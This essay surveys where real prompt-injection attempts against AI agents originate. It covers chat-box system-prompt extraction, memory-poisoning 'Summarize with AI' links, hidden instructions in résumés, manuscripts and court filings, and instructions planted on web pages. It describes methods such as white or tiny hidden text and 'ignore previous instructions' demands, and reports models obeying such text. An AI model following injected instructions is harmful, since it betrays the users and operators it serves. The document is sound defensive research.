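# Where real prompt-injection attempts against deployed AI agents come from

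## What counts as an injection attempt and what its source is

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. The software developer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) write in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that people first saw prompt injection as a way to manipulate a chatbot's replies. It can do more harm when the target is an AI agent, a language model that can take actions through tools, such as sending mail, running code or making payments.

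There are three common answers to where injection attempts against deployed agents come from: public jailbreaks that people copy, instructions in user input, and poisoned documents that an agent retrieves and acts on. These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they don't all address the same question.

The example throughout is a shop with an AI assistant that answers support tickets and can issue refunds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses a very similar example, in which a support worker, human or AI, can issue refunds and some customers try to mislead them.

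### How an agent's input comes together

When a customer writes in, the software around the model builds one long input. It starts with the shop's instructions, for example to be polite and to refund late parcels up to a limit. The customer's message comes next. The software may also search the shop's help pages and product reviews and add the best matches to the input, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

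To get the order history, the model writes a tool call, a request that makes software outside it do something. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's rules for how its models should behave, describes a loop in which the tool's response is added to the conversation as a new message and the model runs again, until it ends its turn. The model also pays out refunds through tool calls, which differ from the call to look up an order only in which tool the model names and what it fills in.

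Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, write a model's input as a triple ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is data segments such as retrieved documents, web pages and tool outputs. The model should obey s and u and use d only as information. OpenAI's rules make a similar distinction. Developers outrank users, and tool messages and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking party grants it.

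That ranking describes how the model ought to behave, but the model's architecture doesn't enforce it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) explains that the same layers process everything as a single sequence of tokens. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C contrasts this with databases, where a programmer can write a query so that the engine never runs the user's text as a command. A language model only predicts the next token, and no equivalent guarantee exists. Developers mark boundaries in the text with role labels, delimiters and written warnings. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

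Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, found a way to measure the problem. They gave a model $g$ a task $s$ and some data $d$, and attached a stray request $x$ to one or the other. The separation score is the average difference between the two outputs:

$$\mathrm{sep}(g) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{D}\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is a distance between output distributions. A model that simply joins task and data together behaves the same way both times and scores zero. Nobody can compute this average exactly, so the team chose requests whose answers were unlikely to appear by chance. In one item, the task is to judge the sentiment of a sentence about a product launch, and the data also contains the question of what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has carried out a request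 that it should only have analysed. None of the models tested reached high separation on 9,160 such items. Prompt engineering and fine-tuning either helped little or made the models less useful.

Those were 2024 models. Reported scores for newer models on injection benchmarks are near perfect, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) note in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that human testers still succeed almost every time. They think this happens because a model infers who is speaking from how the text is written. To test this, they put the same passages of web text in five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recover the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the words stayed the same, the classifier could only learn the effect of the tags.

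They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The model's own reasoning registered as reasoning with 85% probability under the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags, so the tags made almost no difference. This was one conversation on one fairly small open model, though the team reports similar results on others. An experiment on attacks that imitate a model's reasoning provides stronger evidence. Rewording the attacks to remove the imitation, while keeping the argument, cut their success rate from 61% to 10%.

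*ASIDE* (2025) proposes changing the model's architecture. Standard models represent a word with the same vector whether it appears in instructions or data, so ASIDE rotates the vectors for data to make the two differ.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

In direct injection, the person using the system writes the injected text. For example, a customer tells a shop's assistant that a manager has already approved the refund and that the usual limit no longer applies. In indirect injection, a third party puts the text into content that the system later reads. For example, someone posts a product review telling AI assistants to refund every order of that product, and the shop's assistant retrieves the review while handling another customer's ticket. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect injection and demonstrated it against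 Bing Chat. In an indirect attack, the user is a victim rather than the attacker, and as Brodt and colleagues note, one poisoned page can reach everyone whose application retrieves it.

The same sentence can change category when the shop sets up its software differently. If the assistant processes a queue of tickets for the support staff, the customer is an outsider, and a false approval in a ticket is indirect injection. David C describes a similar case in which a job applicant hides a line in a CV and the recruiter's system treats it as an instruction to approve the candidate.

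Some definitions of prompt injection exclude direct attempts, which come from the user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* limits the term to attempts by a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. Under that definition, a customer who types a false approval hasn't made an injection attempt, and a company that used the definition would report no direct attempts, however many it received.

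A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model drop its safety rules. Damianakis and Psounis distinguish jailbreaks, which work against the model's safety training, from injections, which override the instructions of an application or a user. An injection is therefore possible only where such instructions exist. For example, getting a support bot to recommend a competitor is an injection, though it involves no safety rule.

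Brodt and colleagues treat injection and jailbreaking as stages of one attack, in which injection gets the text into the input and jailbreaking gets past the model's refusal. They add that jailbreaking may be unnecessary if the instruction asks for something the model would do anyway. For example, if an assistant routinely issues refunds, an attacker only has to make a fraudulent one look routine.

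An attempt is an instruction that someone has put where an AI system may read it, whether or not any system obeys. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* also distinguishes the presence of an injection from the success of an attack. A security tutorial that quotes an injection doesn't count. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a study of web pages, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) sensibly tested whether the text functions as an instruction to a machine or merely describes one. An attempt needn't be malicious, so a site owner's note telling AI crawlers to go away also counts.

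An agent can also wrongly act on a request meant for a person when nobody has attempted an injection. In an example from Zverev et al., a simulated email assistant was supposed to summarise an email in which a colleague called Daniel asked the recipient to send a confirmation. The assistant called its email tool to reply.

### Author, wording and channel

The "source" of an injection can mean who wrote the instruction, where its wording came from (such as a forum), or which channel carried it (such as an email). A channel is the route by which text reaches the model. Four attempts on the refund assistant show how freely the author, the origin of the wording, and the channel vary.

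| Attempt | Author | Wording | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer types in a role-play prompt found on a forum | Customer | Public jailbreak | Chat message |
| A customer pastes in a complaint letter from a website without reading its last line | Website owner | Original | Chat message |
| A customer uploads a receipt with a hidden line | Customer | Original | Uploaded file |
| A stranger posts a review containing the forum's role-play prompt | Stranger | Public jailbreak | Retrieved document |

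"Copied jailbreak" therefore describes an attempt's wording, while "user input" and "retrieved document" describe the channel it came through. The stranger's review belongs under both wording and channel. Real attempts overlap in this way too. Khodayari and colleagues found jailbreak-style language in 43% of the injections they collected from the web. A pie chart with separate slices for jailbreaks and web pages would have to count those attempts twice or choose a slice arbitrarily.

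Damianakis and Psounis base their taxonomy on a similar separation. They classify attacks by how the attacker constructs the text to subvert the model and leave out how it was delivered, since an attacker can switch channels and keep the same construction. Construction is broader than wording, because two texts can use the same trick without sharing a phrase. The payload is the part of a text that carries the injected instruction, and a template is wording that recurs across many payloads with small changes. Attackers often start from ready-made templates, according to *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025).

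Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that sorting threats by type of attack doesn't tell a designer which component to protect. Knowing the channel an attempt came through helps with that. The wording is useful for filters that look for familiar phrases, although David C warns against relying on such filters because an attacker can keep rephrasing.

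The pasted complaint letter is hard to classify. Greshake and colleagues called this a user-driven injection, in which an attacker tricks the user into entering the malicious text. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) separates direct from indirect injection by the channel the attacker controls, which suggests the letter is direct because it arrives in the user's own message. Brodt and colleagues separate them by the attacker's relationship to the victim, which makes the letter indirect because the customer is a victim. Damianakis and Psounis define direct injection as attacker text in the user's message. The letter fits that definition, but their threat model also assumes that the attacker is the user, which is not true here. If we classify by who wrote the text, as the definitions above do, the letter is indirect injection through a user channel.

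OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives quoted text in a user's message no authority but treats unquoted plain text as a possible instruction from the user. It specifically mentions people who paste in unquoted text they haven't read carefully, and it tells the model to ask before taking any action with serious consequences. User inputs "leak" when the agent treats instructions in text a user pasted in as commands. The term doesn't refer here to private chats becoming public.

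### From placement to effect

Several things have to happen before the stranger's review costs the shop any money. First, the stranger posts it on the site. The assistant's software then fetches it, which happens only if the search ranks the review highly enough for some customer's question. The model has to read the injected line, so the software must not trim it out first. The model then has to follow the instruction and turn it into a tool call, and the call has to take effect.

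An injection attempt typed into chat reaches the model within seconds, while one placed on a web page may sit there for years without any agent fetching it. Comparing channels by the number of attempts placed in each therefore overstates the danger of fetched content relative to chat.

An agent that reads an injection doesn't always follow it. Damianakis and Psounis gathered submissions from two public injection contests, and only about 2% of the distinct entries achieved their objective. Contestants submit many variations, so that rate may not carry over to attackers with a single target. A well-targeted injection can succeed far more often. OpenAI describes an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that posed as a follow-up on restructuring materials and asked the assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside system. In tests where the user asked the assistant to search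 the day's emails for information about new employees, the attack worked half the time.

Even when a model follows an injected instruction, other software can stop the resulting action. OpenAI recommends fixed limits on how much a support agent can refund. ChatGPT checks whether the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and if so, blocks the transmission or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI's engineers analyse attacks as a combination of a "source", which is any way of influencing the system, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Their "source" is closest to the channel.

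The steps of an attack can be far apart in time. Brodt and colleagues describe instructions that wait for a trigger, such as the user saying thanks. Chu describes a retrieved document that corrupts an agent's long-term memory and changes its behaviour weeks later in an unrelated session. An investigator who starts from the harmful tool call may then find nothing nearby that shows where the instruction came from.

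### Who gives which answer

The documentation of OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, warns that attachments and pasted logs or code can carry hostile instructions, whoever sends them, which supports the user-input answer. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) supports the retrieved-content answer, since it describes the danger as coming from the data and tools that a model uses while it completes a query. Khodayari and colleagues and Google's threat-intelligence teams also support that answer, as both searched the public web for attempts. The evidence for copied jailbreaks is recurring language of the kind Khodayari and colleagues found, though a familiar phrase doesn't prove that anyone copied it.

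## The case that attempts come from what users type, click and upload

The chat box is the easiest place to try an injection. Anyone who can open a shop's support page can type into it, and the reply shows whether the attempt worked. Someone who plants the same instruction on a web page may never learn what happened. If people attack where it is easiest to try, most attempts should arrive in text that users submit directly to the system.

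Some users click a button or paste a paragraph without knowing that it contains an instruction. Other people intend an attack but never use the assistant themselves. Instead, they send an organisation a CV or court filing that contains an instruction and hope its software will read the file.

### Attacking the assistant from the chat box

The best-known cases are pranks. Vissers's *Real-world attacks on LLM applications* describes customers who got a Chevrolet dealership's chatbot to offer cars for $1, and someone who tricked the delivery company DPD's chatbot into insulting the company. Both stories date from the winter of 2023–24. Pranks are probably overrepresented in the public record, because people like to share screenshots of them but have good reason to keep quiet about talking a support bot into an undeserved refund.

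Records from operators and security firms don't depend on anyone choosing to share. The security company Lakera sells Lakera Guard, which screens inputs to its customers' AI applications. For its report on the last quarter of 2025, Lakera examined 30 days of activity in those applications, along with play in Gandalf: Agent Breaker, its game in which people try to make AI agents misbehave.

The most common goal was to extract the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. For the refund assistant, that text could reveal the refund limit, the names of the tools and when the assistant pays without asking a person. An attacker who knows these details can write a much better false claim.

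Attackers mostly used two techniques. In one, they wrapped the request in a made-up situation, such as a developer reviewing the model's configuration or homework for a security course. In the other, they put the request inside text formatted like a settings file to evade filters that search for suspicious sentences. Some attackers also switched languages. One prompt began as an English compliance checklist and asked for the configuration in Arabic.

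Lakera's second-largest category was attempts to get restricted content by presenting the task as an analysis, a summary or a piece of fiction. Other attempts were probes with no obvious aim, such as contradictory instructions or sudden changes of mood. Lakera interprets these as reconnaissance. A few attempts made sense only against agents. In some, people tried to persuade an agent to retrieve confidential information from connected document stores. In others, they hid instructions in web pages or files and then asked the agent to process them.

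This evidence for the user-input answer is weaker than it sounds because the sample includes people playing Gandalf, who come to attack, lose nothing by trying again, and pursue whatever goal the game sets. If they supplied much of the data, system-prompt extraction may be popular partly because of how the game's levels are designed. Lakera's published summary ranks the goals but doesn't give counts or the share of the data that came from the game. Lakera also makes its money from companies that worry about these attacks.

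Some of what Lakera counts isn't prompt injection in the stricter sense either. Attempts to get forbidden content are jailbreaks, and a probe that asks for nothing harmful may not contain an injected instruction.

Lakera found that indirect attacks succeeded after fewer attempts than direct ones, and it suggests that early filters work less well when the instruction arrives in outside content. This is another reason to expect high counts from chat, since direct attackers need more tries. Someone who tries forty wordings in a chat box makes forty attempts, while someone who plants an instruction in one product review makes one. Direct attempts could therefore far outnumber indirect ones even if equal numbers of people were behind them. It is much safer to say that most attempts come from user input than to say that most attackers use it.

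### Buttons and pasted text

A user can also deliver an instruction that someone else wrote. Microsoft (2026) documented a one-click version of this and named it "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

A company that sells invoicing software might put a "Summarize with AI" button under a blog post. The button links to an AI assistant's website, with a prompt written by the company inside the web address. Most major assistants accept such links. When a reader clicks, the assistant opens with the company's text in the input box, as if the reader had typed it. Microsoft describes these prompts as running automatically after the click.

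The prompt starts with the request the user expects from the button, to summarise the post. It then tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Many assistants now have a memory, which keeps facts and preferences from one conversation to the next. An assistant that complies saves the company's sentence there, alongside things the user actually said. If the user asks weeks later which invoicing tool to buy, the saved sentence can influence the answer.

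An instruction prefilled by the link has an advantage over one on the page itself, because it arrives as unquoted text in the user's own message and the model has good reason to treat it as the user's wish. Like the pasted complaint letter, it is indirect injection through a user channel. Readers can see the prompt by hovering over the button, which shows the full address, but few people inspect a link before asking for a summary.

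Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one prompt involved a security vendor. The most aggressive prompts were written to store whole paragraphs of marketing copy, including product features and selling points. Every case involved a real business rather than a hacker or scammer. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including CiteMET, a package of ready-made code for the buttons. Their promoters describe them as search-engine optimisation for language models.

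Fifty prompts is a small number, but it probably understates how many companies do this, because the buttons mostly sit on websites and a review of email finds only the links that somebody mailed. The number also doesn't measure how many people clicked or how many assistants saved anything, since each prompt counts once no matter how often its button is used.

Microsoft was looking for attempts to influence memory, and the search it recommends to customers finds links containing words such as "remember" and "trusted". Unsurprisingly, then, all 50 prompts contained a request for the assistant to remember something. A prefilled prompt with another purpose, such as getting the assistant to send a file, could have passed through the same email traffic without being counted.

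There is less evidence on whether the buttons work. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases nobody could still reproduce behaviours reported earlier in its own assistant, Copilot. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider after a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. But the attempts and the commercial motive behind them are real.

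Microsoft lists a separate route in which someone tricks users into pasting a prompt that contains a command to change the assistant's memory. But all the cases it counted used links, so the 50 prompts don't measure how often users paste such prompts.

Pasted injections would be hard to count even for the company that runs the assistant, because its log shows them as messages from the customer. Unless the software records that the text came from the clipboard, an analyst will probably blame the customer for an instruction that a stranger wrote. The same applies to a prefilled link if the log keeps the message but not the link's address. Some of the direct injections in any operator's records may therefore be indirect ones that a user pasted or opened through a link.

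An outsider can submit text through a web form without opening a chat. For example, a support form may feed a shop's ticket queue. Job portals, manuscript submission sites and electronic court filing systems accept file uploads as well as typed text.

Whether these submissions count as user input is debatable. Researchers who study résumés treat the applicant as a third party and call the attack indirect injection. But a submission resembles a chat message in that somebody deliberately delivers it through a channel the organisation has opened, so the agent doesn't have to go looking for it. A résumé screener or a reviewer's chatbot usually produces an opinion and leaves the action to a person, so these cases are weaker evidence about agents than about language models in general. Their advantage over chat logs is that anyone who obtains the files can search them.

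### Résumés

Job applicants have left the largest searchable collection of attempts. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched 196,682 real résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company, for text that software can extract but a person can't see on the page.

An applicant can hide text by colouring it white, shrinking it to one point, placing it beyond the edge of the page or putting it in a layer that the viewer doesn't display. The team's main detector looks for these tricks in two stages. Simple rules first pick out text smaller than about four points, almost the same colour as its background, or so faint that it leaves hardly any ink on the rendered page. GPT-5 then reads each suspicious excerpt and decides whether somebody hid it to influence screening or it is a formatting accident.

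The team also built a second detector, in which a model that can read images compares the rendered pages with the extracted text to find what appears only in the text. They ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand. The second detector costs 134 times as much per file, so they used the rule-based one for the full count.

| Which detector flagged the résumé | Résumés | Checked by hand | Contained deliberate hidden text |
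|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| Rule-based only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Image comparison only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

The precision of the rule-based detector, meaning the share of its flags that are correct, follows from the first two rows:

$$\frac{517 \times 1.00 + 276 \times 0.60}{517 + 276} \approx 86\%$$

About one flag in seven is a false alarm, typically a decorative element or a leftover from file conversion. The last row doesn't rule out a large number of missed cases. If 3% of the 61,151 unflagged résumés contained hidden text, which is more than 1,800 résumés, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. Zhang and colleagues call their prevalence figure a conservative lower bound, but false alarms raise the figure while missed cases lower it, and a sample of this size can't show which effect is bigger.

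In the full collection, the rule-based detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Over 90% of these contain no instruction to an AI. Their hidden text is a list of skills, some invented experience, or the requirements of the job advertisement copied word for word. Zhang and colleagues call this "data injection" and count it because the applicant hid it to sway the software. It isn't prompt injection in the usual sense, though, because it doesn't tell a model to do anything.

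The team found instructions in 9.5% of the 993 flagged résumés in one dataset and 4.3% of the 1,037 in the other. That comes to roughly 140 résumés out of 196,682, or about one in 1,400.

The history of the practice also suggests that most of it has little to do with language models. In the older of the two datasets, which starts in July 2019, the share of flagged résumés stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023. Applicants were already padding their files for software that searched for keywords. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024, which the team tentatively attributes to growing public awareness of prompt injection. It fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025, back within its earlier range. According to the paper's abstract, prevalence has increased noticeably over the past one to two years, which fits 2024 but not late 2025. The estimated number of such résumés in the newer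 dataset kept growing only because more people were applying.

Explicit instructions, by contrast, may be becoming more common. They appear in roughly one in 900 résumés in the newer dataset, which covers July 2024 to November 2025, and one in 2,500 in the older one. But the datasets come from different hireEZ products with different applicants, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The instructions in the résumés are crude. About 60% combine several tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and then to recommend the applicant. Roughly 28% are plain demands, and a few are worded as if the decision had already been made in the applicant's favor. The team found none of the strings that researchers generate by automated search against a particular model. Technology workers supplied the most flagged résumés, but the share of their résumés that was flagged was close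 to average, so the practice isn't limited to programmers.

Ordinary security filters would miss nearly all of the hidden text. On a test set of 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained confirmed hidden text, PromptArmor found seven of the 100 and PromptGuard found five. DataSentinel found 87, but only by flagging almost everything. The low counts are partly a matter of definition, since the filters look for instructions and most of the hidden text has none. Even so, a company relying on such a filter would have a poor idea of what applicants send it. HireEZ has built both of the team's detectors into its products, so it has an interest in the comparison.

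Nobody knows whether the hidden text got anyone an interview. The data contained no hiring decisions, and the team chose not to test attacks on live systems. They suspect that many instructions fail because the software first sorts a résumé into fields such as skills and education, and an instruction to hire the applicant doesn't fit any of them.

*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a test with synthetic résumés, a candidate's advantage from injecting shrank as more candidates did the same. Once most or all of the résumés contained an injection, no candidate gained a systematic advantage. If only one real résumé in 1,400 contains an instruction, few applicants will compete against someone else who injects, so the shrinking advantage does little to discourage the practice.

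### Manuscripts under review

Researchers have a similar motive when they submit papers. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that some had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv. In *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, Lin (2025) checked this by searching the server for phrases such as "give a positive review" and found 18 such manuscripts, one more than Nikkei had reported.

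Ten of the 18 demand a positive review, three tell the model to recommend acceptance, and two do both. The other three outline the whole review, with four strengths to praise and four minor, easily fixed weaknesses. The same searches found nothing on four other preprint servers, and a Google Scholar search found no examples in published papers. According to The Decoder, most of the papers that Nikkei identified came from computer science departments, at 14 universities in eight countries.

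Lin says the 18 are a minimum. Authors could hide a prompt in the version they submit to a conference, which the public can't see, and remove it before posting the paper online. His search would miss those prompts. A keyword search also misses any wording the searcher didn't think of.

Lin infers from the nearly identical wording that authors passed the prompts on to each other. For the short demands, this argument is partly circular, because he found them by searching for that wording. The long outlines are better evidence, because three sets of authors would not have independently written the same text of well over a hundred words.

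The Decoder reports that a professor at KAIST, a South Korean university, called hiding prompts in papers unacceptable and announced the withdrawal of a paper, while Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI. The defence is that many journals and conferences forbid reviewers from using AI, so a hidden prompt is a honeypot, a trap that can only affect reviewers who break the rules.

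Lin replies that a real honeypot would use a neutral or plainly absurd instruction, such as an order to review a different paper, which would expose the reviewer without helping the author. The prompts he found all help the author. They would also fail as traps, because a chatbot that obeys one writes a review that looks like any other favourable review, leaving the author with no proof that the reviewer used a chatbot and little reason to complain.

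The defence also depends on a ban on AI in peer review, which many journals don't have. Lin cites a survey of the top 100 medical journals in which 46% explicitly prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed it within limits and 22% gave no guidance. Among the big publishers, Elsevier prohibits it and Springer Nature permits some use if the reviewer discloses it. A hidden demand for praise would catch reviewers whose AI use is permitted just as easily as those breaking a ban.

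A ban on AI reviewing doesn't excuse an author who hides a prompt in a paper. The machine-learning conference ICML, in an ethics statement that Enago quotes, points out that offering a reviewer a bribe is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. Lin calls hidden prompts a questionable research practice, a category below outright misconduct, because that category doesn't require proof of each author's intent, and some may have copied a prompt without much thought.

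Conference organisers have since set actual traps for reviewers who misuse language models. The Transmitter (2026) reports that reviewers for NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, complained about hidden prompts in the papers they were assessing, and that a similar effort at ICML 2026 caught hundreds of reviewers misusing the models. The computer scientist Sören Auer objected that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the relationship reviewing depends on.

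The ICML result supports the authors' suspicion that reviewers break the rules, but it doesn't justify their choice of prompt. It is also some of the best field evidence that injections in uploaded files work. A reviewer was presumably caught only after giving the manuscript to a model that then followed the hidden text, and this happened hundreds of times.

The traps make attempts harder to count, because the organisers' hidden text is itself a prompt injection. A scan of manuscripts in 2026 could find far more instructions from organisers than from authors, and the researcher would have to read them to tell them apart.

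Controlled tests also show that models often follow hidden instructions. *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,600 experiments on manuscripts from the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences, all published before November 2022, when few people had access to a capable language model. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%, and instructions near the start of a document had more influence. The instructions could change both the tone of a review and its recommendation.

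Those rates apply only once a reviewer has given the paper to a chatbot, and even then, hidden prompts had no effect in Lin's own tests when the user explicitly asked for a negative review or critical comments. Lin cites an estimate that AI may have substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after ChatGPT's release. That estimate doesn't measure how many reviewers gave a chatbot the manuscript, so the share of reviewers exposed to a hidden prompt could be higher or lower.

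### Court filings

In July 2026, a plaintiff tried to influence a judge in a Connecticut court through prompt injection. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, Matthew Elliott, who was suing the New York Bariatric Group without a lawyer, put instructions in three-point white type into a filing, telling any AI model that read the document to agree with it. The law firm Alston & Bird adds that the instructions were also meant to reverse the clerk's denial of an earlier motion.

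Judge Walter Spader found the hidden prompts without a detector. He was going through the docket on paper when he noticed unusual white space, according to Bush and Gray (2026) in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. His ruling of 6 August appears to be the first in the United States to punish a prompt injection aimed at a court.

The court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instruction could not have affected a decision there. The judge held that the attempt itself was wrong, and that it targeted any AI tool a reader might use, including one at the opposing law firm. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes his reasoning at length. Connecticut's new rule on AI deals with unreliable output, such as citations to cases that don't exist, and its drafters had not thought of a litigant who corrupts the input. The judge therefore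 relied on the court's inherent authority. He compared the hidden text to a private message to the decision-maker that the other side can't see or answer.

Elliott's defence resembles the honeypot argument. He told 404 Media that the filing was an audit: if the court used no AI, nobody would ever discover the text, and if it did, the AI's response would confirm that it had processed the document. As with the manuscripts, the response would have confirmed nothing, because the hidden text instructed the AI to agree with the plaintiff, and a court might do that for ordinary reasons. He also didn't mention the possibility that a person would find the text, which is what happened. The judge didn't find the explanation credible, particularly since Elliott had kept hiding messages in new filings after learning of the hearing, though these were jokes, including a link to a SpongeBob clip.

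404 Media gave the motion to ChatGPT and asked for a decision. ChatGPT ruled against Elliott. When the reporters asked about a prompt injection, it said it had noticed the text and ignored it. This was a single trial, and a chatbot's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, but the result suggests that clumsy attempts can fail even though injections often succeed in experiments.

In an earlier case in Brazil, the hidden text did reach an AI system. The security company JetStream reports that a labour court there sanctioned two lawyers for putting instructions in white text on a white background in a petition, after the court's own AI review tool detected and blocked them. The Connecticut judge cited that decision and wrote that the tactic is "now everywhere". Two rulings can't establish how common the tactic is in courts, and most filings are never checked for invisible text.

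Elliott's case can continue, but he now has to file on paper. He pointed out to 404 Media that a paper filing could still carry a prompt injection, because the clerk's office scans those filings and light grey text could survive the scan.

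## The case that attempts come from web pages

Unlike an applicant who hides text in a résumé for a particular reader, someone who puts an instruction on a web page usually doesn't know which AI systems will read it, if any. But adding the text takes almost no effort.

Web pages are also unusually easy to study, because anyone can download a large part of the public web and search it. Khodayari and colleagues did this and counted the instructions to AI systems they found. Google ran a similar search, and researchers at two security companies published cases from their own monitoring. All of them found such instructions on live pages, but they disagree about how many of the people who put them there are serious attackers.

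### Eight pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues took their main sample from the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The sample covered 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). They searched it for 3,963 phrases that tend to appear in prompt injections, checked the matches by hand, and confirmed 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million.

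An agent that opened a thousand random pages a day would come across one of these pages about every four months. But agents don't pick pages at random, and injections are rarer on the 10,000 most popular domains than on those ranked between 100,000th and one millionth, so an assistant that sticks to well-known sites should come across fewer. Attackers can also make agents more likely to find their pages by pushing them up the search results, as they did in two campaigns documented by the security company Zscaler, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*.

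The 9,676 pages belong to only 285 hosts, an average of about 34 pages each. If a site owner adds one line to a page template or to the server's settings, it appears on every page, and the crawl counts every copy. To find more sites, the team also queried Censys and Shodan, search engines that index what internet-connected servers send back. This brought the total to 15,387 instances on 11,722 pages across 2,042 hosts. Because the team searched those two sources specifically for injections, only the Common Crawl figures can be used to estimate how common injections are.

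A few sites dominate the combined data as well. Sixteen hosts have more than 100 instances each. The team reports the other 2,026 hosts in ranges, such as 497 hosts with two to five instances. Even if every one of those hosts is at the top of its range, the number left for the sixteen is

$$15{,}387 - (1{,}389\cdot 1 + 497\cdot 5 + 84\cdot 10 + 35\cdot 50 + 21\cdot 100) = 6{,}823$$

which is 44% of the total. Any percentage of instances therefore depends heavily on what appears on sixteen websites.

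The team describes its count as a lower bound. Its search phrases miss most text in other languages, disguised wording and text inside images, and Common Crawl skips pages behind a login. A site can also send the instruction only to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else. Kumar's *Invisible Prompts Turn AI Summaries into Attack Vectors* describes pages with invisible text on domains that were often active for less than a day, which a monthly crawl would usually miss. Because of these gaps, the count misses careful attackers more often than careless ones.

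### Who writes them and why

In the Common Crawl data, site operators placed 80.6% of the instances on their own sites. Another 17.6% came from contributors whose text a platform hosts, such as employers advertising on a job board. Commenters, the group that would include a stranger posting a poisoned product review, placed only 1.8%, or about 220 instances.

Commenters might matter more on social media, most of which Common Crawl doesn't include. Google said in April 2026 that it would cover social media in a separate study, but it is unclear whether that study has appeared.

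Some employers use prompt injection in job advertisements to try to catch applicants' AI software. The advertisements tell any AI that writes an application to start it with a phrase that reveals that an AI wrote it. Applicants also put prompt injections in their résumés to try to influence employers' software.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the combined data by the injection writers' apparent goals. One instance can have several goals, so the counts add up to more than the total of 15,387 instances.

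| Goal | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote or praise something | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nearly all the disruption attempts are requests for garbage, such as random strings or the word "cabbage" five million times. A long enough answer can reach the limit on how much text a model can handle at once. A much smaller group, 157 instances, contains commands to delete files or database tables.

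Authors who want to protect their content mostly forbid AI systems to train on it or to reuse personal details. In most of the bot-detection cases, the author asks any AI reader to include a specific phrase in its reply, so that automated users can be detected on a forum or sign-up form. Another 598 instances are honeypots, which reveal an agent by telling it to contact an outside address.

Promotional instances include demands that a model cite the page as the authoritative source or write only positive reviews. Just 48 promote a job candidate.

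Only 13 instances are attempts at theft, nine of the system prompt and four of secrets such as access keys. System-prompt extraction topped Lakera's list of attackers' goals in chat, where the attacker can read the reply, but a web page's author gets nothing unless the agent has a way to send the text back.

The team classifies disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but most of the sites do both. Of the 2,042 hosts, 1,864 are in the first group and 1,795 in the second, so at least 1,617 are in both. One site's author tells AI systems to return random numbers and adds that any company training on the site gives up its own intellectual property. The overlap suggests that much of the "offensive" text is there to make scraping less worthwhile, although the two goals on a host may come from different texts.

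The likely targets also suggest that attempts come from web pages. The team concluded from the wording that most were aimed at crawlers and scrapers. Customer-support agents, such as the shop's refund assistant, were the main targets only in small categories such as data theft and destructive commands.

### Where the text sits and how long it stays

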